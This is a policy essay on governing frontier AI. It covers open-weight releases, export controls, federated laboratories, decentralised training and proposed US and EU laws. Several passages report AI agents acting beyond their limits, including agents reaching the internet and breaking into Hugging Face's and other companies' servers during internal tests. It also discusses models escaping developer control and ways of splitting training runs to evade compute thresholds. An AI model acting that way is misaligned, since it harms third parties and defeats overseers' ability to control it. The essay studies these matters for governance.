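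Kapoor and colleagues used this framework to examine earlier studies of misuse, including cyber attacks, biological weapons and disinformation. They found that most of the studies didn't compare open models with what people could already do using search engines or other tools, so the research was too weak to establish the marginal risk. In their own examples, they thought open models added little to automated searches for software flaws, because good tools already existed and defenders could use the models too. They were more worried about fake sexual images of real people, because open image generators had made this abuse easier and defences were poor.

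The finding about cyber attacks is out of date. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6 and found that its safeguards let it help develop exploits. The Firefox result goes further, because it shows an open model producing working attacks cheaply. Models like these add a lot of risk compared with the tools of early 2024.

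The 2024 finding of insufficient evidence has held up better for biology. The laboratory trial with mid-2025 models left their effect on novices uncertain, and it doesn't show what 2026 models can do. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models used for comparison. This shows that the information is easier to obtain, but not how many more people could use it to make a weapon. The framework remains useful if analysts update the baseline and don't treat missing evidence as proof of safety.

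### From "open or closed" to choosing which models

By 2024 the argument over open models had become less absolute. Bateman, Baer and colleagues (2024) brought together experts with a wide range of views for the Carnegie Endowment and reported in *Beyond Open vs. Closed* that the conflict between "pro-open" and "anti-open" camps was receding. That year, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president, found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restrictions permanently. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew.

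*Beyond the Binary* (2026) goes further than the NTIA by reversing the burden of proof. It proposes tiers of release and would let developers open a model only if they have credible evidence that its risks can be managed. This is close to the matched approach. This requirement is very demanding for an advanced model, since tests can't prove that a dangerous ability is absent.

American policy has moved unevenly. In July, Semafor's *White House not ruling out action on open-source AI models* (2026) reported that officials might take further steps over Chinese open models. However, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that in August the government planned to exempt open models from its voluntary safety reviews. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront* reported that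 on 24 November a White House official described the administration's policy as "strong support" for open-weight models.

That exemption is hard to defend on grounds of risk. Nobody can take back weights once they are published, so a test before release is more valuable for an open model than for a closed one. Exempting open models spares small developers a burden, but the government could have spared them by exempting weak models, whether open or closed.

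Companies on both sides of the debate have commercial interests in it, though these don't settle which side is right. Jensen Huang, who heads the chip maker Nvidia, organised a letter against "premature restrictions" on open weights, and open models create more customers for his chips. Anthropic, which earns its money from closed models, declined to sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that sufficiently capable open models could help people use public information to make biological weapons. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* replies that government restriction of innovation and liberty is the greater danger at present.

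Policymakers in Washington are more suspicious of where open models come from than of what they can do. Two Republican committee chairs want to bar government agencies and contractors from using Chinese open-weight models and give American developers of such models more computing power. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* describes a milder idea, requiring companies to disclose publicly that they use Chinese AI. Neither measure would stop a criminal from downloading a Chinese model or cover an American model with the same abilities.

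China has supplied many of the leading open models, and its leaders also want both openness and control. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that when Xi Jinping endorsed open source in July, his next point was the need for "security and controllability". On 16 October the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including the weights of some advanced models. The Standard's *China's new export curbs draw a line around its AI crown jewels* lists three tests for which models the rules would cover:

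- training that took at least 10²⁶ calculations
- at least 2 trillion parameters
- a place among the world's top 10 in certain rankings, which the draft doesn't name

These tests fit cyber risk badly. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, well below the size limit, and Epoch AI estimates that an earlier Z.ai model, GLM-4.7, used less than a twentieth of the calculations set as the threshold in the first test. The ranking test could still cover GLM-5.3, depending on which rankings count. The draft would also exempt open-source technology already in the public domain and offer streamlined procedures, such as automatic licences, for other open-source exports, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*.

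Public comments closed on 15 November, and a source told The Standard that China was expected to adopt the rules by the end of the year. The columnist Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, argues that Beijing is making clear that it can cut off the supply, though it isn't doing so now. Businesses and researchers who rely on these models keep the copies they have but have no guarantee of getting future models. The lag of open models is therefore partly a result of Chinese policy and could grow if that policy changed.

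### When one release is enough

The main objection to openness for all AI is that publication is irreversible, and a single model capable of severe harm could outweigh the benefits of many harmless releases. Suppose developers publish 50 advanced models, and each has a 1% chance of having a severely harmful capability that testing missed. The chance that at least one does is about 40% (1 − 0.99⁵⁰), assuming the testing failures are independent.

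A release can also become more dangerous after the tests end. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all its gains came from further training. It more than doubled its predecessor's performance on exploitation benchmarks, and *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai's description of the model, says that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected". Outsiders with enough skill and computing power could train published weights further in the same way. Testing a model as released therefore can't establish the most that people will be able to do with it.

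Governments have few remedies at that point. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. For a model that no one should have, the right chokepoint is before publication.

Defenders of openness reply that closed models aren't secure either, since thieves may steal the weights and users get around the safeguards. This is true, but a company can fix a faulty safeguard and try to prevent theft. Defenders also argue that permanence benefits honest users, because nobody can withdraw or secretly alter an open model on which a hospital or laboratory depends. This is a real advantage, but hospitals and laboratories can have it without anyone publishing the few models that pose severe risks.

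The argument from marginal risk is a better reply. If people can already download a model with nearly the same ability, refusing to publish another one protects almost nobody. This often justifies releasing models less capable than the best open ones, but not the first release of a severely dangerous capability, because no earlier release has made it available.

Another reply is that concentrated power may be as hard to undo as a published model. This is the most serious reason to resist a general ban on open weights, and it would be strong even if openness did nothing for innovation. But spreading power doesn't require giving everyone every capability. Konwinski's commons, for example, could let many researchers examine a dangerous model without letting anyone download it.

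### What people need besides the weights

Publishing weights may also do less for ordinary people than supporters hope. In *If Open Source Is to Win, It Must Go Public* (2025), Tan and colleagues argue that AI models, unlike ordinary open-source software, take substantial resources to use. Somebody has to provide the computers, adapt the model to its users, run the service and oversee it, and few organisations can do all this. Tan and colleagues therefore want "public AI", meaning public infrastructure and institutions that make open models accessible and govern them in the public interest.

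At one byte per parameter, the 753 billion parameters of GLM-5.3 take up 753 gigabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. So most people who want to use the model will have to go through a company that runs it. That company can set prices, keep records and refuse customers, much as OpenAI can.

Open weights still make a difference, because rival companies can host the same model and compete on price. AISI estimated that a simulated network attack using up to 100 million tokens cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for the closed models it matched them with. People can also wait for smaller models. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models that run on consumer hardware matched frontier performance within a year. Tan and colleagues' argument is therefore more convincing about support and accountability than about price. A school that can afford to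 rent a model may still have no one to adapt it to the local language or check its answers.

The same shortage of skills and equipment doesn't stop serious attackers. A criminal group that can spend $1,000 on an exploit doesn't need a public computing centre, but a small charity might. Without public infrastructure, universal publication could give well-organised attackers most of what they want, while many of the people it was meant to help get a file they can't use.

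Public infrastructure would also change what openness means in practice. A publicly funded computing centre has limited capacity, so someone has to decide which projects run first and what users may do there. The centre could offer harmless models to everyone and record the use of more dangerous ones. But if developers had already published the dangerous models, anyone who disliked the centre's rules could run them elsewhere.

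## Shared control by several institutions

Several governments or institutions could jointly own a public computing centre. Supporters of shared control would extend this to all AI development. But people use the word "federated" for at least four arrangements, and each gives someone different the power to stop a dangerous project.

### Four kinds of federation

States can jointly fund a laboratory, as Canada and Germany have agreed to do with LawZero, a non-profit in Montréal that works on safer AI. Independent laboratories can keep their own models but accept common rules. Professional bodies, such as medical boards, can govern AI within their own fields. Developers can also spread training or data over many sites, though this technical arrangement may not involve shared authority.

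| | What the members share | Who can stop a dangerous project |
|---|---|---|
| Jointly funded laboratory | Costs, and sometimes seats on a governing body | The laboratory's board, the state where it operates, or a funder whose money it can't replace |
| Independent laboratories under common rules | Standards and tests | Each laboratory for itself, and the common body if its powers extend to development |
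| Professional bodies | Authority over AI, divided by field | None of them, though each can keep a product out of its own field |
| Training or data over many sites | Computers or data | The organisation that coordinates the work, or nobody if there isn't one |

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a form of common rules in July 2026. According to *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (Stanger, 2026), laboratories would submit their models to a US-led standards body before release. The body would test for cyber, biological and deceptive abilities, and a model would eventually have to pass before anyone could deploy it in the United States.

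A body with those powers could block a release but not a training run or an internal test like the one that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

Stanger's own objection is about independence. Hassabis modeled his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which the American securities industry funds to regulate itself. She compares it to the Oversight Board that Facebook set up in 2020 to review its decisions about content. Facebook's funding for the board eventually exceeded $200 million, yet in January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg rewrote the platform's speech rules without consulting it. This is a fair warning about any overseer that a company creates for itself. But FINRA also answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency that can reject its rules. A standards body for AI would need a similar supervisor, with enough expertise to notice when the tests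 were too easy.

### What states have promised

LawZero (2026) announced on 16 September that Canada and Germany would provide up to C$300 million. TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI* puts Canada's share at C$150 million and Germany's at €100 million. Both governments have committed to specific sums, although "up to" means they could pay less.

Canada and Germany announced a digital alliance in December 2025 and signed a declaration of intent on AI in February 2026, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026). The Logic's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand* reported that, before the sum was settled, LawZero knew Ottawa would support it but couldn't say how much money it was seeking.

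LawZero plans to use the money for a larger research team, an office in Berlin and its own computing infrastructure in Canada. It is developing "Scientist AI", a system meant to reason transparently and give evidence-based answers without pursuing goals of its own. One intended use is as a guardrail for other companies' models. If the design works, it would reduce the risk that the system acts outside its limits. It wouldn't remove the risk of misuse, because the system could still give dangerous answers to someone who intends harm.

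Canada and Germany are paying for the project, but neither government runs it. LawZero has an independent board, and its non-profit status is meant to keep it "insulated from market and government pressures", a phrase quoted in BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. This insulation makes it harder for a minister to demand faster results or a military product, but also to halt an experiment. In an emergency, Canada would have more power than Germany because the computers will be in Canada. Germany's money is for research at the new German site, according to Unternehmen-Heute's *Deutschland und Kanada wollen Entwicklung von KI "im Dienste des Menschen" vorantreiben*, so withholding it might do little to stop a training run in Canada.

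The CERN and Mistral project is still only a statement of intent, and CERN calls the physics model an "ambition". CERN now reconstructs collisions with a chain of specialised algorithms. The partners hope to train one model on billions of simulated collisions to learn the whole chain, flag unexpected signals and evaluate designs for future detectors. In their announcement, they set no budget, timetable or terms of control.

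CERN has the data and the physicists, while Mistral knows how to train large models, so either could probably end the project by leaving. For a model this harmless, the lack of an agreed way to stop it matters very little. The unsettled terms of access matter more, since a physicist at a small university can't plan research that depends on a model the partners might keep to themselves.

Public AI's *An Airbus for AI* (2025) summarises a proposal by Joshua Tan, Brandon Jackson, Robin Berjon and Diane Coyle for an international frontier laboratory with public and private partners. No government has publicly committed to it. Airbus began in the 1960s because no single European company could compete with Boeing, and it is now the world's largest aerospace manufacturer. Countries such as Canada, Japan and South Korea face a similar problem in AI. Each spends public money on its own strategy, but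 few have much influence at the frontier.

Airbus is a better model for building AI jointly than for keeping it safe. Airbus makes aircraft, but aviation regulators decide whether they may fly. A joint AI laboratory would likewise need an outside body to approve its models, and its member governments would be poor candidates if they had staked money and prestige on its success.

Governments have found it easier to commit money to computers than to a joint laboratory. *A CERN for AI-assisted science?* (Koukoulopoulos, 2026) cites C$2 billion over five years from Canada and up to €10 billion from the EU for as many as seven large computing sites. Koukoulopoulos, a mathematician, wants public money to also pay for frontier AI systems for academic research. Researchers would get basic access free and apply for more when a project needed it. He points out that OpenAI used an unreleased model for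 its claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid motion, so scientists outside the company couldn't have used the same tool even if they had been willing to pay.

An independent public system would have to be very large to keep up with the biggest companies. Stanger cites an estimate that the largest cloud companies will spend $700 billion on new infrastructure in 2026. The total commitment to LawZero is less than 0.05% of that, which is enough to fund research on checking companies' models but not to build a competing one.

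### What polycentric governance needs

The theory behind most proposals for shared control comes from Vincent and Elinor Ostrom. In 1961, Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren described American metropolitan areas as "polycentric" because many formally independent bodies, including cities, counties and special districts, made decisions there. They thought these bodies worked as a system only to the extent that they took account of one another, by competing, making contracts, cooperating, or bringing their disputes to a central body.

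Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails* draws several conditions for success from Elinor Ostrom's studies of shared resources. The people who use the resource make the rules and bear the consequences. They learn what rules are needed by using the resource and watching each other use it. They also have overlapping ways to monitor use and enforce the rules, so one failure doesn't bring down the rest. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom also wrote that lasting communities tend to impose small penalties at first and heavier ones for repeated or serious offences.

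Local control can coexist with a higher authority. In eastern Spain, associations of farmers divide the water within each canal, and a tribunal in Valencia settles disputes between them. The tribunal has met every Thursday for at least five centuries.

The conditions fit some parts of AI much better than others. *Shared information* is plentiful where people use AI in the open. A hospital's doctors can see when a diagnostic tool makes mistakes and tell colleagues elsewhere. But a laboratory can't watch its rivals' training runs the way a farmer can watch a neighbour's sluice gate. Two of the companies that Claude models broke into during tests learned of it only from Anthropic. In frontier development, members would need inspectors and compulsory incident reports to get the kind of information that farmers get by watching each other.

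People also differ in how much of *a stake in the outcome* they have. A doctor who relies on a bad tool may harm her own patients and face a lawsuit, whereas strangers may bear most of the damage when a frontier model escapes. Governments that fund a joint laboratory have mixed motives. Canada's industry minister praised the LawZero investment partly for supporting good jobs. That is a reasonable aim, but it gives a government some reason to keep a project going.

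The *ability to sanction* may be the hardest to supply. Maine's lobster fishers could destroy an offender's traps, but expelling a member of an AI federation doesn't remove any copy of the weights it already has. The other members need to be able to withhold something the offender can't easily replace, such as chips, computing time or permission to sell in their markets. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes a polycentric design for AI based on the institutions of liberal democracies, and leaves open how it would work elsewhere. A federation that includes China couldn't assume that courts or a free press would enforce its rules in every member state.

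Ostrom also defended polycentric action on climate change, arguing that cities, regions and countries should cut emissions in parallel instead of waiting for a global treaty, because they could try different approaches and learn from them. Cosmos Institute uses this argument against a single framework for AI. But emission cuts add up, so a city that acts alone still does some good, whereas containment fails if any one party fails to maintain it. The climate argument therefore supports variety in how people use AI much more than variety in how they contain it.

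### Two designs that mix federation with control

Cosmos Institute reaches a similar division with a different argument. It first criticises activists who want to move authority over AI from companies and regulators to affected communities. Such plans rarely specify who belongs to a community or how to stop an organised minority from speaking for everyone. Communities would also need someone to pay for computers, set technical standards and settle disputes over data, and voluntary agreement alone is unlikely to provide this.

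One proposal would have existing institutions share control of AI. Oncologists learn what makes AI safe in cancer medicine by treating patients with it, so a central regulator can't have that knowledge in advance. A licensing body could refuse to certify practices that use unsafe tools. Insurers could charge more when doctors ignore professional norms, and a hospital's purchasing officer could refuse to buy the tools. An AI company would then have to satisfy many independent bodies, which is harder than winning over one regulator.

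A reader of the essay reasonably objected that Ostrom's farmers wanted to preserve the resource they used, whereas taxi drivers asked to judge a driverless car may call it unsafe because it threatens their jobs. Professional bodies can also approve a tool that harms customers if their members profit from it. Having several bodies helps only when their interests differ, as a doctor's and an insurer's often do.

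Cosmos Institute's plan leaves the security of frontier models' weights and the thresholds for certain dangerous capabilities to states, acting alone or together. The institute also concedes that no number of domain institutions can end the concentration of frontier development in a few companies.

Stanger, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, starts from the same concentration of power but gives the local role to civil society. She proposes small AI systems that each serve one community, with limited computing power and an expiry date. A county historical society might run one on its deeds, newspapers and recorded interviews. Every answer would cite its source, residents' corrections would go into the archive, and the system would shut down after three years unless the society's board renewed it. Open protocols would link these systems, and people could take their history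 with them when they changed provider.

She wants tiered access to AI capabilities. Users would have to prove their identity and location to use the most dangerous ones, much as drivers must hold a licence, but anyone could use the rest.

| | Cosmos Institute | Stanger |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary uses | Professional bodies, universities and other associations set norms in their fields | Libraries and other local institutions run small systems |
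| Dangerous capabilities | States set thresholds and secure the weights | Only identified users get access |
| Pressure on frontier developers | Buyers, insurers and licensing bodies can refuse their products | Users can leave and take their data |
| Main gap | Professional bodies can't see inside a laboratory | An identity check doesn't show what a user intends |

Both designs are matched approaches because they govern dangerous capabilities differently from everything else. They also depend on separating the two, which is difficult with general-purpose models because a medical board, for example, can decide how doctors use a chatbot but not who holds its weights.

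Stanger's plan has a further problem with the most dangerous models. She objects that Anthropic alone decided in April to limit its most capable model to about 50 partners, and that the US government's own review relies on classified tests. These are good reasons to want a more accountable authority, but a library board isn't equipped to judge whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. Her tiers would need technical experts, and someone would have to appoint and supervise them.

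She has some evidence that ordinary people can handle difficult policy questions. In 2024 Taiwan's government brought together 447 citizens online to discuss fraudulent adverts that used faked videos. Support for forcing platforms to reveal how their algorithms work fell by 27.5 points after the citizens considered the trade-offs, and nearly nine in ten backed labels for AI-generated content. Such discussions are a good way to decide what a society will tolerate, but they are too slow for urgent decisions such as whether to interrupt a training run.

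Stanger estimates that a first federation of 100 to 150 institutions would cost about $1 billion to $1.5 billion over three years, or roughly $10 million per institution. A historical society could hardly afford that alone, so whoever pays could gain influence over local systems that are supposed to be independent.

### A severe capability under shared control

Suppose several institutions jointly develop a model that might have a severe capability. Each has a 50% chance of noticing the danger in time, and each has a 98% chance of keeping its own copy secure for a year. The numbers are invented, and the table assumes that the members' successes and failures are independent:

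| Members | Chance of a halt if any one member can order it | Chance of a halt if a majority must have noticed | Chance that at least one copy leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 2% |
| 3 | 88% | 50% | 6% |
| 5 | 97% | 50% | 10% |
| 9 | 99.8% | 50% | 17% |

In this example, adding members makes a timely halt much more likely if any one member can order it alone, but no more likely if a majority must vote for it. Real members would talk to each other, so one that found good evidence could persuade the others, though a member that expected to profit from the project might be hard to convince.

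Each extra member also brings a smaller gain, while the risk of a leak keeps growing. Going from five members to nine raises the chance of a halt by less than 3 percentage points and the chance of a leak by about 7.

The five institutions could instead share one copy of the model, kept at a single site where every member has the right to inspect it and halt the work. In the example, this would keep the 97% chance of a halt with a 2% chance of a leak. As with a single global project, the host state could still expel the inspectors and keep the model, unless the other members supplied chips or staff that the site needed every month.

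Even under shared control, the voting rule should vary with the risk. If any one of five members can halt the work, and each independently has a 5% chance of objecting without good reason, about 23% of harmless projects will be halted. A physics collaboration would find that intolerable, but it may be acceptable for a model that could help start an epidemic.

### Training without a single data centre

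Training a model across many sites could defeat all these arrangements. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two practices that people often confuse. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates several distant data centres, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. In decentralised training, many contributors supply computers and no central body is in charge.

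Both practices can use a method called data parallelism. Each site trains its own copy of the model on a different part of the data and periodically combines its changes with those of the other sites. This used to require very fast connections within one building. Newer algorithms can cut the communication by a factor of up to 500, so ordinary internet connections may be enough. During the training of INTELLECT-1, a model built with computers from many contributors, the sites combined their changes only once every 38 minutes.

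This could weaken controls that rely on large data centres in two ways. First, it could help developers conceal large training runs. If a law applies to runs of at least 10²⁶ calculations, a developer could split a run of 2 × 10²⁶ equally among four cloud companies, so that each handles 5 × 10²⁵, half the threshold. The law would still cover the run, but no company could tell from its own records. The companies might detect the run by sharing and comparing records of how much data their customers' machines exchange and with which addresses, but the developer can disguise the pattern.

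The other is the loss of an off switch. With distributed training, a government can order the coordinating company to stop. In a fully decentralised network, contributors could join without anyone's approval and the remaining computers would carry on when some dropped out, so police could close a hundred sites without ending the run. If people also used such a network to operate the finished model, there would be no data centre to disconnect. No training network was fully decentralised when Kryś and colleagues wrote in July 2025, although some developers were aiming for this.

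The method also protects dangerous models poorly. Under data parallelism, every site needs a copy of the model, so the weights could leak from any of them. A hospital group might accept this risk for a narrow diagnostic model because patient records could stay in the hospitals that created them, but taking the same risk with a virology model would be reckless.

Large data centres still matter, because training over slow connections doesn't reduce the computation a model needs. By mid-2025, start-ups had trained models of about 10 billion parameters across continents, but these did worse on benchmarks than other models of their size. Big companies can adopt any improvement in the method and combine it with far more chips. Kryś and colleagues therefore expect export controls on chips to stay useful for the foreseeable future. They are less confident about rules that assume an inspector can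 find the one building where a model is trained. They want cloud companies to verify their customers and monitor workloads before developers learn to divide their training runs.

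## One law with graded duties

Cloud companies are unlikely to verify customers and monitor workloads consistently unless they are all required to, which usually takes a law. Lawmakers could write a separate law for each danger, but many current proposals rely on a single law covering every large developer. That law would sort AI systems by a common procedure and impose heavier duties on the more dangerous ones, much as NIH did with recombinant DNA experiments in 1976.

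### Uses and models in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sorts AI by what people use a system for and by how capable the model behind it is. The definitions and maximum fines are the same across the EU.

The Act bans a short list of uses, including social scoring, manipulative techniques that cause significant harm, and the mass scraping of photographs to build face-recognition databases. It classes others as "high-risk", including AI in products that already need outside safety checks, such as many medical devices, and AI for listed purposes such as hiring, credit scoring, policing and border control. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, document their work, keep logs and make human oversight possible. Chatbot providers mostly have to make clear that users are dealing with a machine, and providers of spam filters have almost no duties.

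General-purpose models have separate rules. All providers of these models must publish a summary of the training data and have a copyright policy, and most must also write technical documentation. If a model poses "systemic risk", its provider must also test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six calculations per parameter for each token of training text. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, which gives 6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹), or about 3 × 10²³ calculations, roughly a thirtieth of the threshold. CERN expects its physics model to match GPT-3 in complexity, so with a similar amount of training it would also be far below the threshold.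 The Act also exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research.

The compute threshold isn't final. A provider can argue that a model above it poses no systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below it based on its abilities and number of users. This flexibility matters for models like GLM-4.7, which Epoch AI estimates was trained with fewer than 5 × 10²⁴ calculations, less than half the EU's threshold.

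Several bodies share the decisions. EU legislators wrote the list of bans, and the Commission can amend the high-risk list and the compute threshold. Companies first classify their own products, and national authorities supervise most high-risk uses. The Commission supervises general-purpose models and can order a provider to restrict or withdraw one.

Classifying AI both by use and by model helps when capabilities need different kinds of rules. The Act doesn't restrict a model for writing persuasively, but it treats AI intended to influence how people vote as a high-risk use. A model like Astra would come under the systemic-risk rules whatever its customers used it for. But those rules impose the same general duties whether the danger is a biological virus or a network attack, so the provider's own risk assessment has to account for the differences.

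The Act also mostly exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. OpenAI never intended to release the model behind the Hugging Face attack, so the Act probably would not have covered it.

Many of the high-risk rules do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. The law postponed the duties for listed purposes from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. It also bans AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026.

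### Anthropic's draft bill

In autumn 2026, Anthropic gave members of Congress a draft bill. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes it as an early, private draft that puts the company's June policy framework into legal form. The framework covers developers of very large models if they have more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

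These companies would all have the same basic duties: to test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans and reports, protect whistleblowers, and tell the Commerce Department about major incidents. Outside evaluators registered with the department would review each developer regularly and have 72 hours to report an imminent danger of the kinds the bill lists.

The conditions for halting a model are much stricter. The risk must be foreseeable and near-term, and must involve more than $1 billion in damage or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. It must also come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could seek to halt a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington. According to Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), some frontier AI laws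 already use the same harm levels to define critical incidents or risks.

The draft's list of causes is sensible because it includes the three capabilities with the strongest case for strict control and leaves out persuasion, which an authority with power over models could itself abuse.

The harm levels are harder to apply. Baker Botts notes that none of the incidents that leading laboratories recently disclosed caused that much harm. A court might still have been able to act in July, since the test concerns what could happen next and hundreds of agents were breaking into another company's servers. But the judge would have had to decide how likely a catastrophe must be to justify acting. If a model has a 1% chance of helping to kill 10,000 people, the expected number of deaths is 100, although most likely nobody will die. Someone would also have had to alert the Commerce Department, and OpenAI's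 own alarms went off a week late.

Requiring a judge's approval protects companies from an official who acts on weak evidence or favours a competitor. Anthropic has reason to want that protection, because export controls made its Mythos 5 model temporarily unavailable that summer.

### Hazard levels and resident examiners

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a November policy outline, proposes that the US government classify AI hazards before deciding what developers must do. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would agree on a set of hazard levels and the safeguards for each. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. These bodies would have six months to publish the levels and would test them against real incidents.

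The outline draws on the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Both schemes assign safeguards to a fairly specific hazard. A general-purpose model is harder to classify because it can be dangerous in several ways. Suppose a model rates 2 for biology, 4 for cyber and 3 for loss of control. If the agencies give it a single level, that level must be 4, and biologists will face restrictions that only the cyber risk justifies. Separate ratings would fit the model better, if safeguards can restrict one capability without restricting the others.

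Federal examiners would work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, with full access to their facilities and models. They would check the safeguards as each model was being built, but would have no say over its political content or the company's business decisions. The outline compares them to the officials who oversee large banks and nuclear plants, and to the Pentagon staff who work in weapons factories. Such examiners would have been more useful in the Hugging Face case than a review before release. An OpenAI team had noticed agents reaching the internet in late May, and an examiner with access to its records could have pressed managers to respond.

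Examiners who spend years in one company may start to share its outlook, so they would need to rotate between companies. They would also need a way to act on what they found. The outline gives them access but doesn't specify who could stop a training run.

Its third part, on use, would require AI for high-risk military and intelligence missions to pass documented risk assessments and independent tests, as weapons do. Contractors that knowingly concealed serious risks could face civil liability. According to the outline, legal protections designed for conventional military equipment can currently shield AI companies when their models fail.

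### Who could stop a model

Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published her own framework on 7 October. *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026) says NIST should write standards for systems that could cause catastrophic harm. Systems that have dangerous capabilities or could improve themselves in ways that bypass safety controls would get closer review. Developers could not release a covered model until an independent audit confirmed that it met the standards. They would therefore have to show that a model was safe enough before release, whereas under Anthropic's draft the government would have to show that it was too dangerous.

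On 30 November Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked for stronger powers than his company's draft contains. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, bases his proposed legislation on five principles, which Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out in detail:

- Developers would assess risks when they start training a new frontier model and when they start using it internally, as well as before release.
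- Government agencies or approved outsiders would test and audit models, and the authorities could stop the release, training or internal use of one that posed an unacceptable risk.
- Independent evaluators would work inside companies with almost the same access as employees.
- A developer would have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor.
- The authorities could block a model at a given capability level if its safeguards did not meet the standard for that level.

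The waiting period limits how fast AI can be used to build better AI. Even if building each successor took no time, a 90-day wait would allow only about four generations a year, and a 60-day wait about six. Anthropic is trialing a 14-day wait, which would allow 26. The limit slows only companies that obey it, and the responsible agency would need to know what counts as "using" a model to improve another.

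California already has a law with graded duties. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The law relies on disclosure, incident reports and fines, and gives the state no general power to block a model.

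Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes recommendations that Governor Gavin Newsom released on 18 November. Under them, the state would set baseline standards, require independent tests during training as well as deployment, and be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It could also limit the use of AI systems to design their own successors. Newsom had recently signed two related laws, which set up a framework for independent verification organisations and a state register of AI auditors.

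Two House bills would give the power to different national security agencies. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that the AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the American AI Security Act, which would require developers to submit models to the National Security Agency (NSA) before release. The NSA would have 30 days to evaluate a model and could extend that by another 30.

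The table shows where each law or proposal stood in early December 2026:

| | Who or what is covered | What can stop a model | Who decides | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Most AI sold or used in the EU | Serious systemic risk | The European Commission | In force, with many high-risk duties postponed |
| California's SB 53 | Training above 10²⁶ calculations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Nothing in the current law | The state, if it adopts the November recommendations | In force |
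| Anthropic's draft | Very large models, plus high revenue or research spending | Near-term risk above the stated harm levels | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Private draft |
| Hazard-level framework | The most advanced models | Not specified | Federal agencies set the levels | Policy outline |
| Cantwell's framework | Systems that could cause catastrophic harm | Failure to pass an audit | An independent auditor, applying NIST's standards | Policy outline |
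| Amodei's principles | Developers at or near the frontier | Unacceptable risk, or safeguards too weak for the capability | A public authority | Proposal |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Systems above set training costs and revenue | A serious incident outside testing | Homeland Security | In a House committee since July |
| American AI Security Act | Foundation models the Commerce Department defines | Failure to follow the NSA's recommendations | The NSA | Referred to two House committees in November |

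### How much officials should be free to decide

Whoever can move a model into a stricter tier can delay one company's product and approve another's. The broader the legal test, the easier it is to do this for political or commercial reasons. A test like "unacceptable risk" gives officials much more discretion than Anthropic's fixed harm levels do.

The federal government's existing reviews show the danger of leaving the criteria unpublished. Under an executive order signed in June, companies may voluntarily give the government access to advanced models for up to 30 days before release. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the criteria were confidential. Neither the government nor the companies had to publish the results or say whether a company had taken part. As a result, outsiders could not tell whether officials were treating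 two similar models alike.

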